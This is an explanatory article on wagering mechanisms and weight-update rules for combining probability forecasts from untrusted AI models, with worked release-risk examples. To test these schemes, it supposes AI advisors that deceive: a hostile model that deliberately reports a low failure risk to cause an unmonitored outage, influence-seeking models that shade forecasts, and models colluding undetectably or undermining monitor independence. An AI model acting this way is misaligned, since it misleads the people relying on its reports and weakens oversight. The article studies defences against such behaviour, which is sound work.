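# Weighting untrusted AI advisors by track record with wagering mechanisms

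## The problem and the terms it needs

A wagering mechanism is a set of rules for combining forecasts from several sources that nobody can vouch for. Each source stakes something on its forecast, and once the outcome is known, the rules move stakes from the less accurate sources to the more accurate ones. Economists and computer scientists developed these rules for human forecasters. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) adapted them to decide, round after round, how much influence each forecaster should have. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) applied them to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents.

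Suppose a company changes its software every day. Before each change goes live, the release manager asks ten AI models for the probability that it will cause a failure. Assume for now that every change ships regardless of the forecasts, which only determine how many engineers stay on call that night. By the next day, the manager knows whether the change caused a failure and must decide how much to trust each model's next forecast. Some models may be poor at the task. One may come from a vendor that earns more when customers rely on its model. Another may understate the risk of a particular bad change so that no engineers are on call the night it ships. The manager cannot inspect the models and can judge them only by their forecasts and the outcomes.

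Meta already runs something close to this. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning model that scores every code change for the risk of a production incident, alongside a filter based on track record. One of Meta's AI coding tools works from preset instructions called runbooks. A runbook's changes can go live without human review only if its last 60 days show no production incidents, few reversals, few rejections by reviewers and enough changes to judge by. A runbook with a history of reversals can't skip review, even if its code is identical to that of a runbook that can. Meta uses this filter to judge the sources of code changes, whereas the release manager has to judge forecasters, but in both cases trust depends on the record. The outcomes exist too, since engineers at the unnamed company in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining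 Risk of Code Changes* (2026) tie some outages to the particular change that caused them.

### Forecast, loss, weight, wager, regret

The release manager is the *principal*, the person or system that consults the advisors and acts on the combined forecast. An *advisor* is any source of forecasts, here an AI model. The older literature, written with people in mind, mostly uses the term "expert". Each day is one round. Every advisor reports a *forecast* p, its probability that the change will fail. The outcome r is known the next day, and is 1 if the change failed and 0 if it did not. The *loss* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the forecast was. The usual choice is the squared error, (p − r)², whose average over many forecasts is called the Brier score.

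An advisor's *weight* is its share of influence on the combined forecast, and the weights add up to one. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the ten reports. With no track record yet, each advisor starts with a weight of 0.1. Suppose that on the first day eight advisors report 5%, one reports 20% and one reports 70%. The combined forecast is 13%, so few engineers stay on call, and the change fails. The eight advisors each lose about 0.90, the one at 20% loses 0.64, and the one at 70% loses 0.09. The combined forecast's loss is 0.757, slightly less than the advisors' average loss of 0.795. Because squared error is convex, the combined forecast's loss is never greater than the expected loss from picking one advisor at random in proportion to weight.

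The advisor that reported 70% should not get all the weight, because it may report 70% every day. If one change in twenty fails, doing so gives an average loss of 0.47 a round, while reporting 5% every day gives an average loss of less than 0.05. One outcome is weak evidence, so weight should move a little at a time. An advisor's *wager* is the amount it puts at risk on one forecast, and in a track-record scheme it comes out of the advisor's weight. An advisor that holds a weight of 0.1 and wagers half of it can lose at most 0.05 that day. The scheme then moves the wagers from advisors with above-average losses to advisors with below-average ones. The simplest formula for this is the weighted-score mechanism.

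*Regret* is the principal's total loss minus the total loss of the advisor who turns out best in hindsight. If after 250 days the principal's total loss is 14 and the best advisor's is 11.5, regret is 2.5, or 0.01 a day. A method is *no-regret* if average daily regret goes to zero as the number of days grows. Because regret is relative to the best advisor, a principal with ten useless advisors can have zero regret and still forecast badly.

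### Two cheaper ways to set the weights

The principal could permanently give every advisor the same weight. That assumes the advisors are about equally able, as Luo and colleagues point out, and it works badly when the weaker ones share a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, because models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote taken without ever checking the answers gives no way to tell which model that was. Using past outcomes helps. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts of real events from 1,121 pairs of language models, each model weaker than the strongest in its group. When the coefficients were fitted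 to other, already resolved questions, 28.1% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6.2% when the forecasts were simply averaged. Some of that gain may come from rescaling, since the fitted coefficients did not have to add up to one.

The principal could also ask each advisor how sure it is and weight the answers accordingly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it thought it could settle. Over the 87 valid ones, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Letting the model choose the problems probably made it look worse, because it was more likely to pick problems where it overestimated its chances. Still, it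 tended to give higher estimates to the problems it settled, so a principal with a record of its past results could have used those estimates. The problem looks milder on multiple-choice questions, where *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 5 of 15 frontier models scored worse than a guesser who picks one of four answers at random and reports 25% confidence. These are honest errors, but a vendor that knows stated confidence gives an advisor more influence also has an incentive to inflate it.

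### Why the squared error rewards honesty

Suppose an advisor believes that today's change has a 70% chance of failing. Here "believes" means only that 70% is the number it would give if it had nothing to gain from another. If it reports p, then by its own lights it faces a 70% chance of losing (1 − p)² and a 30% chance of losing p². Its expected loss is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

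The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can remove it. The other term is zero when p is 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so the advisor does best by reporting 70%. Similarly, for any belief b, the expected loss is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is smallest when p = b. A *proper loss* is one that an advisor minimises in expectation by reporting the probability it believes. It is also called a proper scoring rule in the forecasting literature.

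Plenty of reasonable-looking losses are not proper. The absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, is one:

| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the absolute error, the advisor does best by claiming certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) makes the same point with a weather forecaster whose pay equals the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, she earns 0.54 on average by reporting those probabilities and 0.70 by claiming that sun is certain.

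The formula also gives the expected loss that an advisor adds by lying, which is the squared distance between its report and its belief. Small lies add very little. Shading a forecast by five percentage points raises the expected loss by 0.0025, so an advisor with even a slight outside reason to shade will do it. Properness makes honest reporting the best choice only for an advisor that cares only about its loss.

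Training can make a loss affect an AI model's forecasts, whether or not the model cares about the loss in any sense. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on resolved news questions with five different proper losses as the reward. Training on the squared error lowered its Brier score on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. In theory all five losses favour the same honest report, but they produced noticeably different forecasters, with average gaps between stated probability and observed frequency ranging from 0.043 to 0.095. A proper loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a given model will get close to the best report. Once training is over, a bad score doesn't change how the model answers later questions. The score then gives an incentive only to whoever trains, selects or prompts the model, unless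 the model itself reasons about how the principal will score it.

### Three kinds of bad advisor

An *ignorant* advisor reports what it believes but knows little. This is the easy case, because its losses accumulate and its weight falls without anyone having to consider its motives. The weight doesn't have to fall to zero, though. An advisor that reports the long-run failure rate every day loses very little and can keep a respectable weight without telling the principal anything about the change at hand.

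An *influence-seeking* advisor wants weight for its own sake. Freeman and colleagues had people in mind: forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team that gave perks to its top 2%, and pollsters whose FiveThirtyEight ratings were correlated with their influence on the site's election forecasts. A vendor that charges per query has the same incentive. Such an advisor reports whatever raises its expected weight. Research on wagering mechanisms aims to make honest reporting do that, so that the principal can use an influence-seeking advisor as safely as an honest one. Most results assume a *myopic* advisor, one that cares only about its weight in the next round.

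The *hostile* advisor wants weight so that it can cause a bad decision. It may believe that tonight's change has a 70% chance of bringing the system down and report 5%. By the formula above, the lie adds about 0.42 to its expected loss for the day, but lying is still worthwhile if the advisor values the outage more than the weight it would lose. Rules that reward honesty determine how much weight it can expect to lose by lying, but they don't prevent the lie.

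Any of these advisors could have given a forecast of 5% on a change that then fails, so a scheme has to work even when no one can tell which kind of advisor made the forecast. Three questions test whether it does.

1. Does honest reporting pay? A mechanism is *incentive-compatible*, or truthful, if an advisor does best, by its own beliefs, to report those beliefs. What the advisor wants here is weight, which depends on everybody's losses, so a proper loss is not enough; Freeman and colleagues show that a standard way of updating weights can reward a false report even under the squared error.
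2. Does the combined forecast stay close to the best advisor? Regret answers this, and the answer can hold even against advisors and outcomes chosen by an adversary.
3. How much harm can a bad advisor do before its weight is gone? Low regret does not settle the matter. Regret adds up losses that cannot exceed 1 a day, and a single night's outage with nobody on call may cost the company more than a year of slightly worse forecasts.

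### Why ask this of AI models now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists problems of this kind among the research it wants done. It announced them in August 2025 in *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, as part of the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI now puts at over £27 million. The agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, begins with the sycophantic and deceptive behaviour of current frontier models. UK AISI takes this behaviour as arguable evidence that the models act strategically, and asks how they will choose what to reveal as they get better at it. Reasoning from incentives has an advantage over testing, which shows only how the current model behaves. It assumes that the advisor will find a lie that benefits it if one exists, so its conclusions should also hold for later models.

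AISI also expects AI systems to collude in ways people cannot. A model may be able to make its promises believable by showing another model its code or written reasoning. Models may also coordinate without exchanging messages, in patterns that investigators used to human cartels would miss. Some safety proposals have AI models monitor one another and rely on the monitors being independent. AISI asks exactly how those proposals need to define independence.

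Models from different makers can still make correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 resolved forecasting questions to GPT-4o-generation models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Part of this correlation arises because each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, so a surprising outcome makes all the models wrong in the same direction. The correlation still limits how much averaging helps. Averaging ten equally good advisors whose errors correlate at 0.77 removes about a fifth of the error variance, whereas it would remove nine tenths if their errors were independent. Models can also be wrong together because they learned from the same text or because they colluded, and the principal cannot tell which from ten separate loss records.

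## Scoring advisors against one another in a single round

The release manager learns little about an advisor from a single loss, because the loss also depends on whether the change happens to fail. A 5% forecast of failure loses about 0.90 if the change fails but only 0.0025 if it works. Comparing the advisors on the same question removes most of this effect. An advisor's *relative loss* is its loss minus the weighted average loss of all advisors in the same round.

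Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) built a betting scheme on this comparison in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. It is the *weighted-score mechanism*, and it extends an earlier scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak in which everyone had to stake the same amount. In *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) worked out the version that uses the squared error. Every advisor reports a forecast and puts up a wager w, on a scale where all the wagers add up to one. Once the outcome is known, the advisor receives

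w × (1 − its own loss + the average loss),

where the average counts each advisor's loss in proportion to its wager. An advisor with exactly the average loss gets its wager back.

The payments always add up to the total wagered because, over all advisors, the first term contributes 1, the second subtracts the average loss, and the third adds it back. Each loss and the average loss are between 0 and 1, so the bracket is between 0 and 2. This means no payment can be negative and no advisor can more than double its wager.

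### A round with three advisors

Suppose advisors A, B and C forecast whether tonight's change will fail.

| Advisor | Wager | Forecast | Loss if it fails | Holding if it fails | Loss if it works | Holding if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.595 | 0.64 | 0.395 |
| B | 0.3 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.321 | 0.36 | 0.321 |
| C | 0.2 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.084 | 0.01 | 0.284 |

If the change fails, the average loss is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.23, and advisor A receives 0.5 × (1 − 0.04 + 0.23) = 0.595. If the change works, the average loss is 0.43 and A receives 0.395.

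Settling up between each pair of advisors gives the same result. The advisor with the larger loss pays the other the product of their two wagers times the difference in their losses. When the change fails, C pays A 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.077 and pays B 0.039, while B pays A 0.018. That leaves A up 0.095, B up 0.021 and C down 0.116, as in the table. Over many such rounds, one advisor pays another on average exactly when the other's forecast is closer to the true probability. B's report is an arbitrage because B gains 0.021 whether or not the change fails.

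### Why the truth pays

An advisor's own loss enters its payment twice, once directly and once as part of the average. Collecting the two gives

w × (1 − (1 − w) × its own loss + the other advisors' losses, each times its wager).

The advisor has no control over the last part. The rest is a constant minus w(1 − w) times its own loss, so the advisor maximises its expected payment by minimising its expected loss. If the loss is proper, it does so by reporting its belief, whatever the others report and however much they stake.

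The formula also implies that an advisor that believes b and reports p expects to lose w(1 − w)(p − b)² by lying. If A believes 80%, it expects to hold 0.555 after an honest report and 0.545 after claiming certainty. The hostile advisor that believes 70% and reports 5% expects to lose 0.038 if its wager is 0.1, which is more than a third of its stake. If its wager is 0.95, the same lie loses it about 0.020, or 2% of its stake, because the mechanism then compares the advisor mostly with itself. A real weakness of the mechanism is that an advisor has the least incentive to be honest when it already dominates the combined forecast, which is also when a lie does the most damage.

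Racetrack betting does not reward honesty in this way. In a *parimutuel* pool, bettors stake money on an outcome, and those who were right split the whole pot in proportion to their stakes. Suppose an advisor thinks failure is 60% likely, but three quarters of the money is already on failure. A small winning bet returns 1.33 times the stake on failure and 4 times on success. The advisor therefore expects to get back 0.80 per unit bet on failure and 1.60 per unit bet on success, so it bets on success even though it thinks failure is more likely.

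Lambert and colleagues turn this pool into their mechanism in two steps. First, they multiply every net payoff by the share of the money on the winning side, so each advisor does best by backing the outcome it thinks likelier, however the others bet. But an advisor that thinks an outcome 60% likely still places the same bet as one that thinks it 90% likely. So in the second step they let advisors report probabilities, and use a proper scoring rule instead of marking each advisor right or wrong.

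### What each property gives the principal

Both papers start from a list of properties that a principal might want, and check them one by one.

*Budget balance* means that total payments equal total wagers whatever the outcome, so the inaccurate advisors pay the accurate ones. If the principal instead paid each advisor separately by a proper score, the principal would have to supply the money, and the total would grow with the number of advisors. When the currency is weight, budget balance also means that the weights still add up to one after the round.

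*Individual rationality* means that an honest advisor never expects to lose by taking part. By its own beliefs, no other report has a smaller expected loss than its own, so it expects the average loss to be at least as large. This keeps advisors willing to stake something. An honest advisor can still lose, since one advisor can gain only if another loses. Lambert and colleagues defend this, arguing that a scheme in which nobody could lose would reward uninformed and even misinformed advisors.

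*Anonymity* means payments depend on forecasts and wagers, not on who made them. A famous vendor's model gets the same terms as an unknown vendor's, and the principal doesn't need an opinion of either before starting.

*Homogeneity* means that multiplying every wager by the same factor leaves everyone's share of the pot unchanged. The principal can therefore put 1% or 50% of all weight at stake without changing the formula.

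*Proportionality* means that an advisor's expected share rises as its own forecast gets closer to the true probability, and falls as another advisor's does. Honesty alone would not help the principal much, because an ignorant advisor can be honest. Under proportionality, an ignorant advisor has a smaller expected share than a better-informed one, so advisors have a reason to examine the code more closely before they answer.

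*Normality* is a related condition, defined for any proper loss. If an advisor changes its report in a way that raises its own expected payment, nobody else's expected payment rises. Luo and colleagues describe this from the rival's side, saying that an advisor should expect to earn less when it thinks another's forecast has improved. This makes the advisors compete, but it also means they profit from each other's mistakes. An advisor that has noticed a bug can expect to earn more if the others have missed it, so the principal should collect forecasts in secret and not count on the advisors to inform one another.

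The 2008 paper adds *monotonicity*, which means that a larger wager increases whatever gain or loss an advisor expects. This is convenient when wagers are small and fixed, but it also means that an advisor free to choose its wager will usually pick the minimum or the maximum.

### Why no other formula will do

The weighted-score mechanism has all of these properties, and very little else does. Take any rule that divides the whole pot among the advisors, gives nobody a negative share, and varies smoothly with the forecasts (it must be twice continuously differentiable). Lambert and colleagues proved in 2014 that such a rule is anonymous, proportional, homogeneous and sybilproof if and only if it pays each advisor

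w × (1 + κ × (average loss − its own loss)),

where the loss is the squared error and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. Sybilproof here means that advisors with identical forecasts can merge or split their wagers without changing anyone else's payment.

With κ = 1 this is the mechanism above, and with κ = 0 each advisor gets its wager back. A value in between has the same effect as letting each advisor stake only the fraction κ of its wager, so the mechanisms the theorem allows differ only in the size of the stakes.

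The squared error comes from proportionality, which requires that getting closer to the truth always helps, by an amount that depends only on the distance. If the principal requires only that switching to the true probability helps the advisor and hurts the others, any smooth proper loss between 0 and 1 can replace the squared error. The 2008 theorem belongs to this second case and assumes budget balance, anonymity, truthfulness, normality and sybilproofness. Without homogeneity, the scoring rule may also change with the total amount wagered.

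The proof begins with equal wagers. When an advisor reports the true probability, its own expected share is at its maximum and every other advisor's is at its minimum, so a tiny change in that report has no first-order effect on any expected share. This holds whatever a second advisor reports, so the interaction between the two reports (the cross-derivative of any share) must average to zero if the first advisor's report is the true probability. By the same argument, it must average to zero if the second advisor's report is the true probability. The interaction takes only two values, one if the event happens and one if it does not, and if these average to zero under two different probabilities, both are zero. Every share is therefore a sum of separate terms, one for each advisor's report.

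The other conditions then determine the terms. Each term must be a proper score of one report, and proportionality allows only the squared error. Anonymity makes the terms the same for everyone, and since the shares add up to one, whatever an advisor loses on its own score must go to the others in equal parts. Sybilproofness extends the result to unequal wagers, because an advisor that stakes three euros must receive the same total as three advisors with the same forecast who stake one euro each. This determines the payouts when all wagers are whole multiples of some small unit, and continuity extends them to all other wagers.

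How restrictive the theorem is depends on how much one needs its conditions. With two advisors, requiring normality excludes no further budget-balanced rules. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) derives normality from budget balance in that case, because what one advisor gains the other loses. With three or more, normality excludes some sensible rules. Lambert and colleagues give an example in which the forecasts of half the advisors set the scale for scoring the other half. Such a rule would help on a day when all forecasts fall between 2% and 8% and the change works, since the squared errors then differ by at most 0.006 and hardly any money would move without the rescaling. The rule is truthful and budget-balanced, but it is neither normal nor sybilproof.

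### Small stakes and the impossibility result

Hardly any money changes hands on ordinary days either. In the three-advisor round, A staked 0.5 and could lose at most 0.105, while C staked 0.2 and could lose at most 0.116. Once the forecasts were in, both were certain to keep the rest. A forecast an 80% chance of failure and C forecast 10%, so they could have bet a further 0.08 against each other at even odds. By their own forecasts, A's expected gain from that bet would be 0.048 and C's would be 0.064.

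A mechanism is *Pareto optimal* if it leaves no such side bet available. Under such a mechanism, whenever two advisors disagree, at least one of them could lose its whole wager. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, showed that the weighted-score mechanism is not Pareto optimal. They also proved that no wagering mechanism can be Pareto optimal, truthful and individually rational without sometimes needing outside money. This holds even for the weak form of truthfulness, in which honesty is never worse than lying but may be no better.

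Unused budgets are a serious defect for people betting their own money. Freeman and colleagues argued in 2017 that Pareto optimality attracts participants, while truthfulness makes their forecasts accurate. For the release manager, who is transferring weight rather than money, small transfers are mostly an advantage. A rule that took away all of A's weight after one bad night would overreact, because a well-calibrated 80% forecast is on the wrong side one time in five. Small transfers become a drawback when a bad advisor has to lose its influence quickly.

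### The rivals

Freeman's 2018 thesis, *Eliciting and Aggregating Information for Better Decision Making*, describes two compromises between truthfulness and Pareto optimality. The double clinching auction is truthful in the weak sense but not fully Pareto optimal, though it came much closer than earlier truthful mechanisms in simulations on real contest data. The *parimutuel consensus mechanism* keeps Pareto optimality but gives up truthfulness.

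The parimutuel consensus mechanism goes back to Eisenberg and Gale in 1959, and Freeman and Pennock (2018) studied its properties in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*. Each advisor reports a probability to a software proxy, which bets on its behalf in a racetrack pool. The proxies keep switching sides until none can do better, which sets a single price for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. Advisors with forecasts above the price have then bet their whole wager on the event, and those with forecasts below it have bet theirs against it. An advisor whose forecast equals the price may bet only part of its wager, so that the two sides match.

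With A, B and C the price settles at 0.60, which is B's forecast. A puts all of its 0.5 on failure, C puts all of its 0.2 on success, and B adds 0.133 on success to balance the pool. If the change fails, A holds 0.833, B holds 0.167 and C holds nothing. If it works, A holds nothing and B and C hold 0.5 each.

However, an advisor can now sometimes expect more profit by misreporting its belief. B believes failure is 60% likely, so it expects no profit from any bet when a contract on failure is priced at 0.60. If B reports 66% instead, that price rises to 0.66 and the price of a contract on success falls to 0.34. B's proxy then buys about 0.17 success contracts, each worth 0.40 by B's real belief, for an expected profit of 0.01. A would hold the same bets after any report above 60%, so it has no reason to report its belief precisely.

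These problems shrink in large pools. Freeman and Pennock proved that the mechanism becomes truthful as the number of participants grows, in the sense that honest reporting gives the best payoff on average over the others' reports. They then tested it with randomly drawn wagers on 1,643 sets of forecasts from an online sports contest, each containing between 64 and 1,574 forecasts. When wagers were as unequal as wealth often is, with a fifth of the participants holding four fifths of the money, 0.07% of participants could have gained by misreporting, compared with none when wagers were equal. But those few could have gained an average of 1.55 times the average wager, and participants with large wagers have the most power to move the price. Freeman and Pennock also found that profitable misreports were relatively rare in pools of 10 to 50 and became rarer as the pools grew. The mechanism is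 close to its worst case when a principal has ten advisors and one or two of them hold most of the weight.

A lottery avoids the impossibility result. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) computes the weighted-score payments, then hands out lottery tickets in proportion to them, and one winner takes the whole pot. In the example, if the change fails, A wins the pot with probability 59.5%, B with 32.1% and C with 8.4%. Each advisor's expected payment is the same as before, so honest reporting still maximizes it. Any advisor can lose their whole stake, so no side bets are left over, and the mechanism is Pareto optimal as well as truthful, budget-balanced and individually rational.

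Chen and colleagues concede that the payoffs are very volatile and that everyone but the winner loses. They suggest running the lottery only some of the time, or pairing advisors at random and scoring them on deliberately noisy outcomes with a correction for the noise. The lottery is a reasonable way to award a cash prize, but it would be a very bad way to set weights. The principal would rely on a single advisor each round, and roughly one time in twelve that advisor would be the one that had just been badly wrong.

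The last alternative is a market with continuous trading. Advisors buy and sell a contract that pays 1 if the change fails, and its price serves as the combined forecast. Advisors can see the price move, learn from it, and trade again when a new test result arrives. This is a clear advantage over the weighted-score mechanism, which takes only one forecast from each advisor.

Lambert and colleagues list several weaknesses of markets. A well-informed trader may not have enough money to move the price. A trader that agrees with the current price has no reason to trade, so nobody learns that it agrees. Traders may hold back what they know, or first trade against it to mislead the others. With few traders, orders may go unmatched.

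An automated market maker can solve the matching problem. Under a *market scoring rule*, each trader replaces the current forecast with its own and earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast, while the principal pays the traders' net earnings. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) adapts this to traders with little money. Each trader deposits its budget in advance, and the market forecast moves only part of the way toward its report, with a payoff scaled down to match. This also weights traders by what they wager. But the release manager needs a separate forecast from every advisor to build ten track records, and a market price does not provide those forecasts. Separate forecasts also let the manager discard outliers and see how far the advisors disagree.

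### Advisors that learn from one another

The proof that advisors do best by reporting truthfully assumes *immutable beliefs*, meaning that an advisor would not revise its probability on learning what the others report. People often behave this way, and Chen and colleagues think reality is closer to this assumption than to its opposite, in which everyone draws every possible inference from everyone else. It is less clear whether this holds for AI models, since one model may have good reason to treat another's answer as evidence.

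Lambert and colleagues examined the opposite extreme in 2014. Their players begin with the same prior probabilities, receive different private information, and reason correctly about what the others' behaviour reveals. Honest reporting is then no longer quite optimal. A player's report matters more to its payoff when the others have wagered a lot. If large total wagers tend to go with the event happening, the player should shade its report upward, and if they tend to go with the event not happening, it should shade downward. The size of the shading is

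−Cov(w/W, X) / (1 − E[w/W]),

where w is the player's wager, W is the total wagered, and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The covariance measures how far the player's share of the total moves together with the outcome, given what the player knows.

Their example has three players and an event with even odds. The first player knows nothing and bets 1 for fun. The second knows the outcome and bets 10. The third receives a signal that either proves the event will not happen or leaves the player unsure. It bets 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. A large pot is therefore a sign that the event will not happen. The first player thinks the event has a 50% chance, but does best by reporting 42/85, or about 49.4%.

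The bias is small here. It is at most the player's expected share of the wagers divided by one minus that share, so it vanishes in a large group. For an advisor that expects to hold a tenth of the total, the bound is 0.11, which would be enough to matter. According to Lambert and colleagues, every non-trivial wagering mechanism has this problem, because budget balance makes each player's payoff depend on what the others wager. Luo and colleagues cite the bias as one reason to redesign the payment for AI models.

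A principal can remove the bias by setting the wagers. If each advisor must stake a fixed fraction of its known weight, the total staked carries no information about tonight's change, so the covariance is zero and honest reporting is optimal again. An advisor may still infer a lot about its rivals' reports, but this changes only how much it expects to earn, not which report has the highest expected earnings. Immutable beliefs are therefore a much weaker assumption when the principal sets the stakes than when the advisors do.

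### Why would anyone take the bet?

Based on their own beliefs, A, B and C expect to hold 0.555, 0.321 and 0.264 after the round. These amounts add up to 1.14, but there is only 1 to share, so they cannot all be right. If C knew that A and B were as rational as itself and had better information, it would treat their willingness to bet as a reason to doubt its own beliefs.

Economists know this as the *no-trade* problem. Milgrom and Stokey proved in 1982 that people should not bet against each other under certain conditions, which Lambert and colleagues summarise as a shared prior, rational updating, and common knowledge of both. The least-informed advisor should then decline to bet, since it can expect only to lose. The next-least-informed advisor then becomes the expected loser, so it should decline too. Individual rationality does not prevent this, because it holds only for advisors that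 stick to their own beliefs.

Real people bet anyway because they are overconfident, start from different priors, or enjoy it. Lambert and colleagues assume that their Bayesian players get some entertainment value from betting. AI models presumably need another reason, and the obvious one is a subsidy. The principal can add a fixed sum to the pot, and a larger sum attracts more advisors, including poorly informed ones. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes a version in which forecasters share a client's payment in proportion to their wager times their score, on top of the usual weighted-score payments.

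The principal can also join the round as a player, with its own forecast and its own stake. It then loses money on average only to advisors that are more accurate than it is. Suppose the release manager enters the long-run failure rate of 5% every day. An advisor that also reports 5% every day gets the same score and wins nothing from the manager. An advisor can gain from the subsidy only if it knows something about the specific change being released.

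Because the advisors bet with weight they did not bring themselves, the principal can also require each of them to stake some of it every day. A poorly informed advisor then loses weight on average. If the principal lets advisors sit out, that advisor can keep its weight indefinitely by staying silent whenever it expects to lose.

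## Turning each round's payoff into a lasting weight

The amount each advisor holds at the end of one round can serve as its weight in the next. After a few hundred rounds, the weights summarize how each advisor has performed relative to the others. The rule for updating the weights should make the combined forecast nearly as accurate as the best advisor's and give no advisor a reason to lie. Since the 1990s, machine learning has had rules that achieve this accuracy, but they leave advisors a small incentive to lie.

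### The standard method and a profitable lie

The *multiplicative weights* method starts every advisor with a raw weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies each raw weight by 1 − η × loss, where the *step size* η sets how strongly one outcome counts. An advisor's share of influence is its raw weight divided by the total. A variant called *Hedge* multiplies by e^(−η × loss) instead, which is almost the same when η is small. After T rounds with K advisors, both have regret of order √(T ln K), and no method can guarantee a better rate for bounded losses in general.

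Freeman and colleagues constructed a case in which multiplicative weights rewards a false report even though the loss is proper. Advisor 1 believes that the change has a 50% chance of failing, and everyone else reports 0%. With three advisors and a step size of 0.5, advisor 1 can expect these shares in the next round:

| Advisor 1's report | Share if the change fails | Share if it works | Expected share |
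|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46667 | 0.30435 | 0.38551 |
| 53% | 0.47077 | 0.30059 | 0.38568 |
| 55% | 0.47334 | 0.29794 | 0.38564 |
| 60% | 0.47917 | 0.29078 | 0.38497 |

Lying benefits advisor 1 because its share is its raw weight divided by the total. If the change fails, the other two advisors lose half their raw weight, and the total drops to 1.875. If it works, they keep all of it, and the total is 2.875. An extra 0.01 of raw weight therefore adds 0.0028 to advisor 1's share after a failure but only 0.0024 after a success, so advisor 1 gains by overstating the chance of failure.

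The gain here is tiny. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) cites an earlier proof that under Hedge an advisor's best report differs from its belief by at most order 1/√T. A principal could reasonably accept that. But with exact truthfulness, an advisor needs to know nothing about the algorithm or the other advisors to choose its best report, and any guarantee about the advisors' reports also applies to their beliefs.

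Other plausible rules do much worse. One is gradient descent, in which the principal adjusts the weights after each round in the direction that would have reduced the combined forecast's squared error. Freeman and colleagues consider ten equally weighted advisors, nine of which report a 0% chance of failure while the tenth believes the chance is 60%. With a step size of 0.1, their formula gives the tenth advisor an expected weight of 0.152 if it reports 60% and 0.175 if it reports 100%. Gradient descent favours advisors whose reports moved the combined forecast towards the outcome, and a more extreme report moves it further.

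### If advisors cared about raw weight

Dividing by the total would not discourage honesty if advisors wanted raw weight instead of a share, as Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) assume in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*. Each advisor's raw weight would then depend only on its own reports and the outcomes, and an update is truthful if and only if the number that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule. Multiplicative weights with squared error already meets this condition. A group of advisors that wants to maximise its combined raw weight also does best when every member is honest, because each member's reports affect only that member's weight.

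Freeman and colleagues object that doubling every advisor's raw weight would not change anyone's influence, so it should not make any advisor better off. That seems right for the release manager, because a vendor that charges per query earns more only if its model's share of the total weight goes up.

Most of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's paper concerns a principal that measures its own performance by absolute error, as FiveThirtyEight mainly did when it rated pollsters. Under the standard update, an advisor that believes failure is 49% likely reports 0%. If a second advisor is certain of failure and reports 100%, the principal sees a tie, although the two beliefs together favour failure. A principal that must answer yes or no can end up with four times the loss that the best advisor's true beliefs would have incurred. With honest advisors, the factor is two.

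Switching to a truthful update helps only partly. The best deterministic version Roughgarden and Schrijvers found lowers the factor to about 3.41, and a randomised version reaches 2.62. They also proved that under mild conditions no weight-based method, truthful or not, has vanishing average regret here. Suppose one advisor always reports 50% and another always claims certainty and is right half the time. Both have an average absolute error of 0.5, but their average squared errors are 0.25 and 0.5. The first advisor also does better under every other strictly proper score, so a truthful update gives it more weight, even though the two are equal by the principal's own measure. A principal can avoid this problem by also measuring its own performance with a proper loss.

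### Staking a fraction of each weight

Freeman and colleagues keep the realistic assumption that advisors want a larger share, and change the update. Each advisor stakes a fraction η of its weight in the weighted-score mechanism and keeps the rest. If its weight is π, its next weight is

(1 − η) × π + η × π × (1 − its own loss + the average loss).

The terms simplify to

new weight = π × (1 − η × relative loss).

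This is the *Weighted-Score Update*, or WSU. It looks like multiplicative weights with the relative loss in place of the loss. Because the mechanism pays out exactly what the advisors stake, the new weights add up to one without being divided by their total, which is the step that made lying profitable.

WSU gets its truthfulness from the weighted-score mechanism. In each round, an advisor stakes part of its weight and keeps the rest. The part it keeps is fixed before the round begins, and the payment for the part it stakes falls linearly as its own loss rises. With a proper loss, the advisor therefore still does best by reporting its belief.

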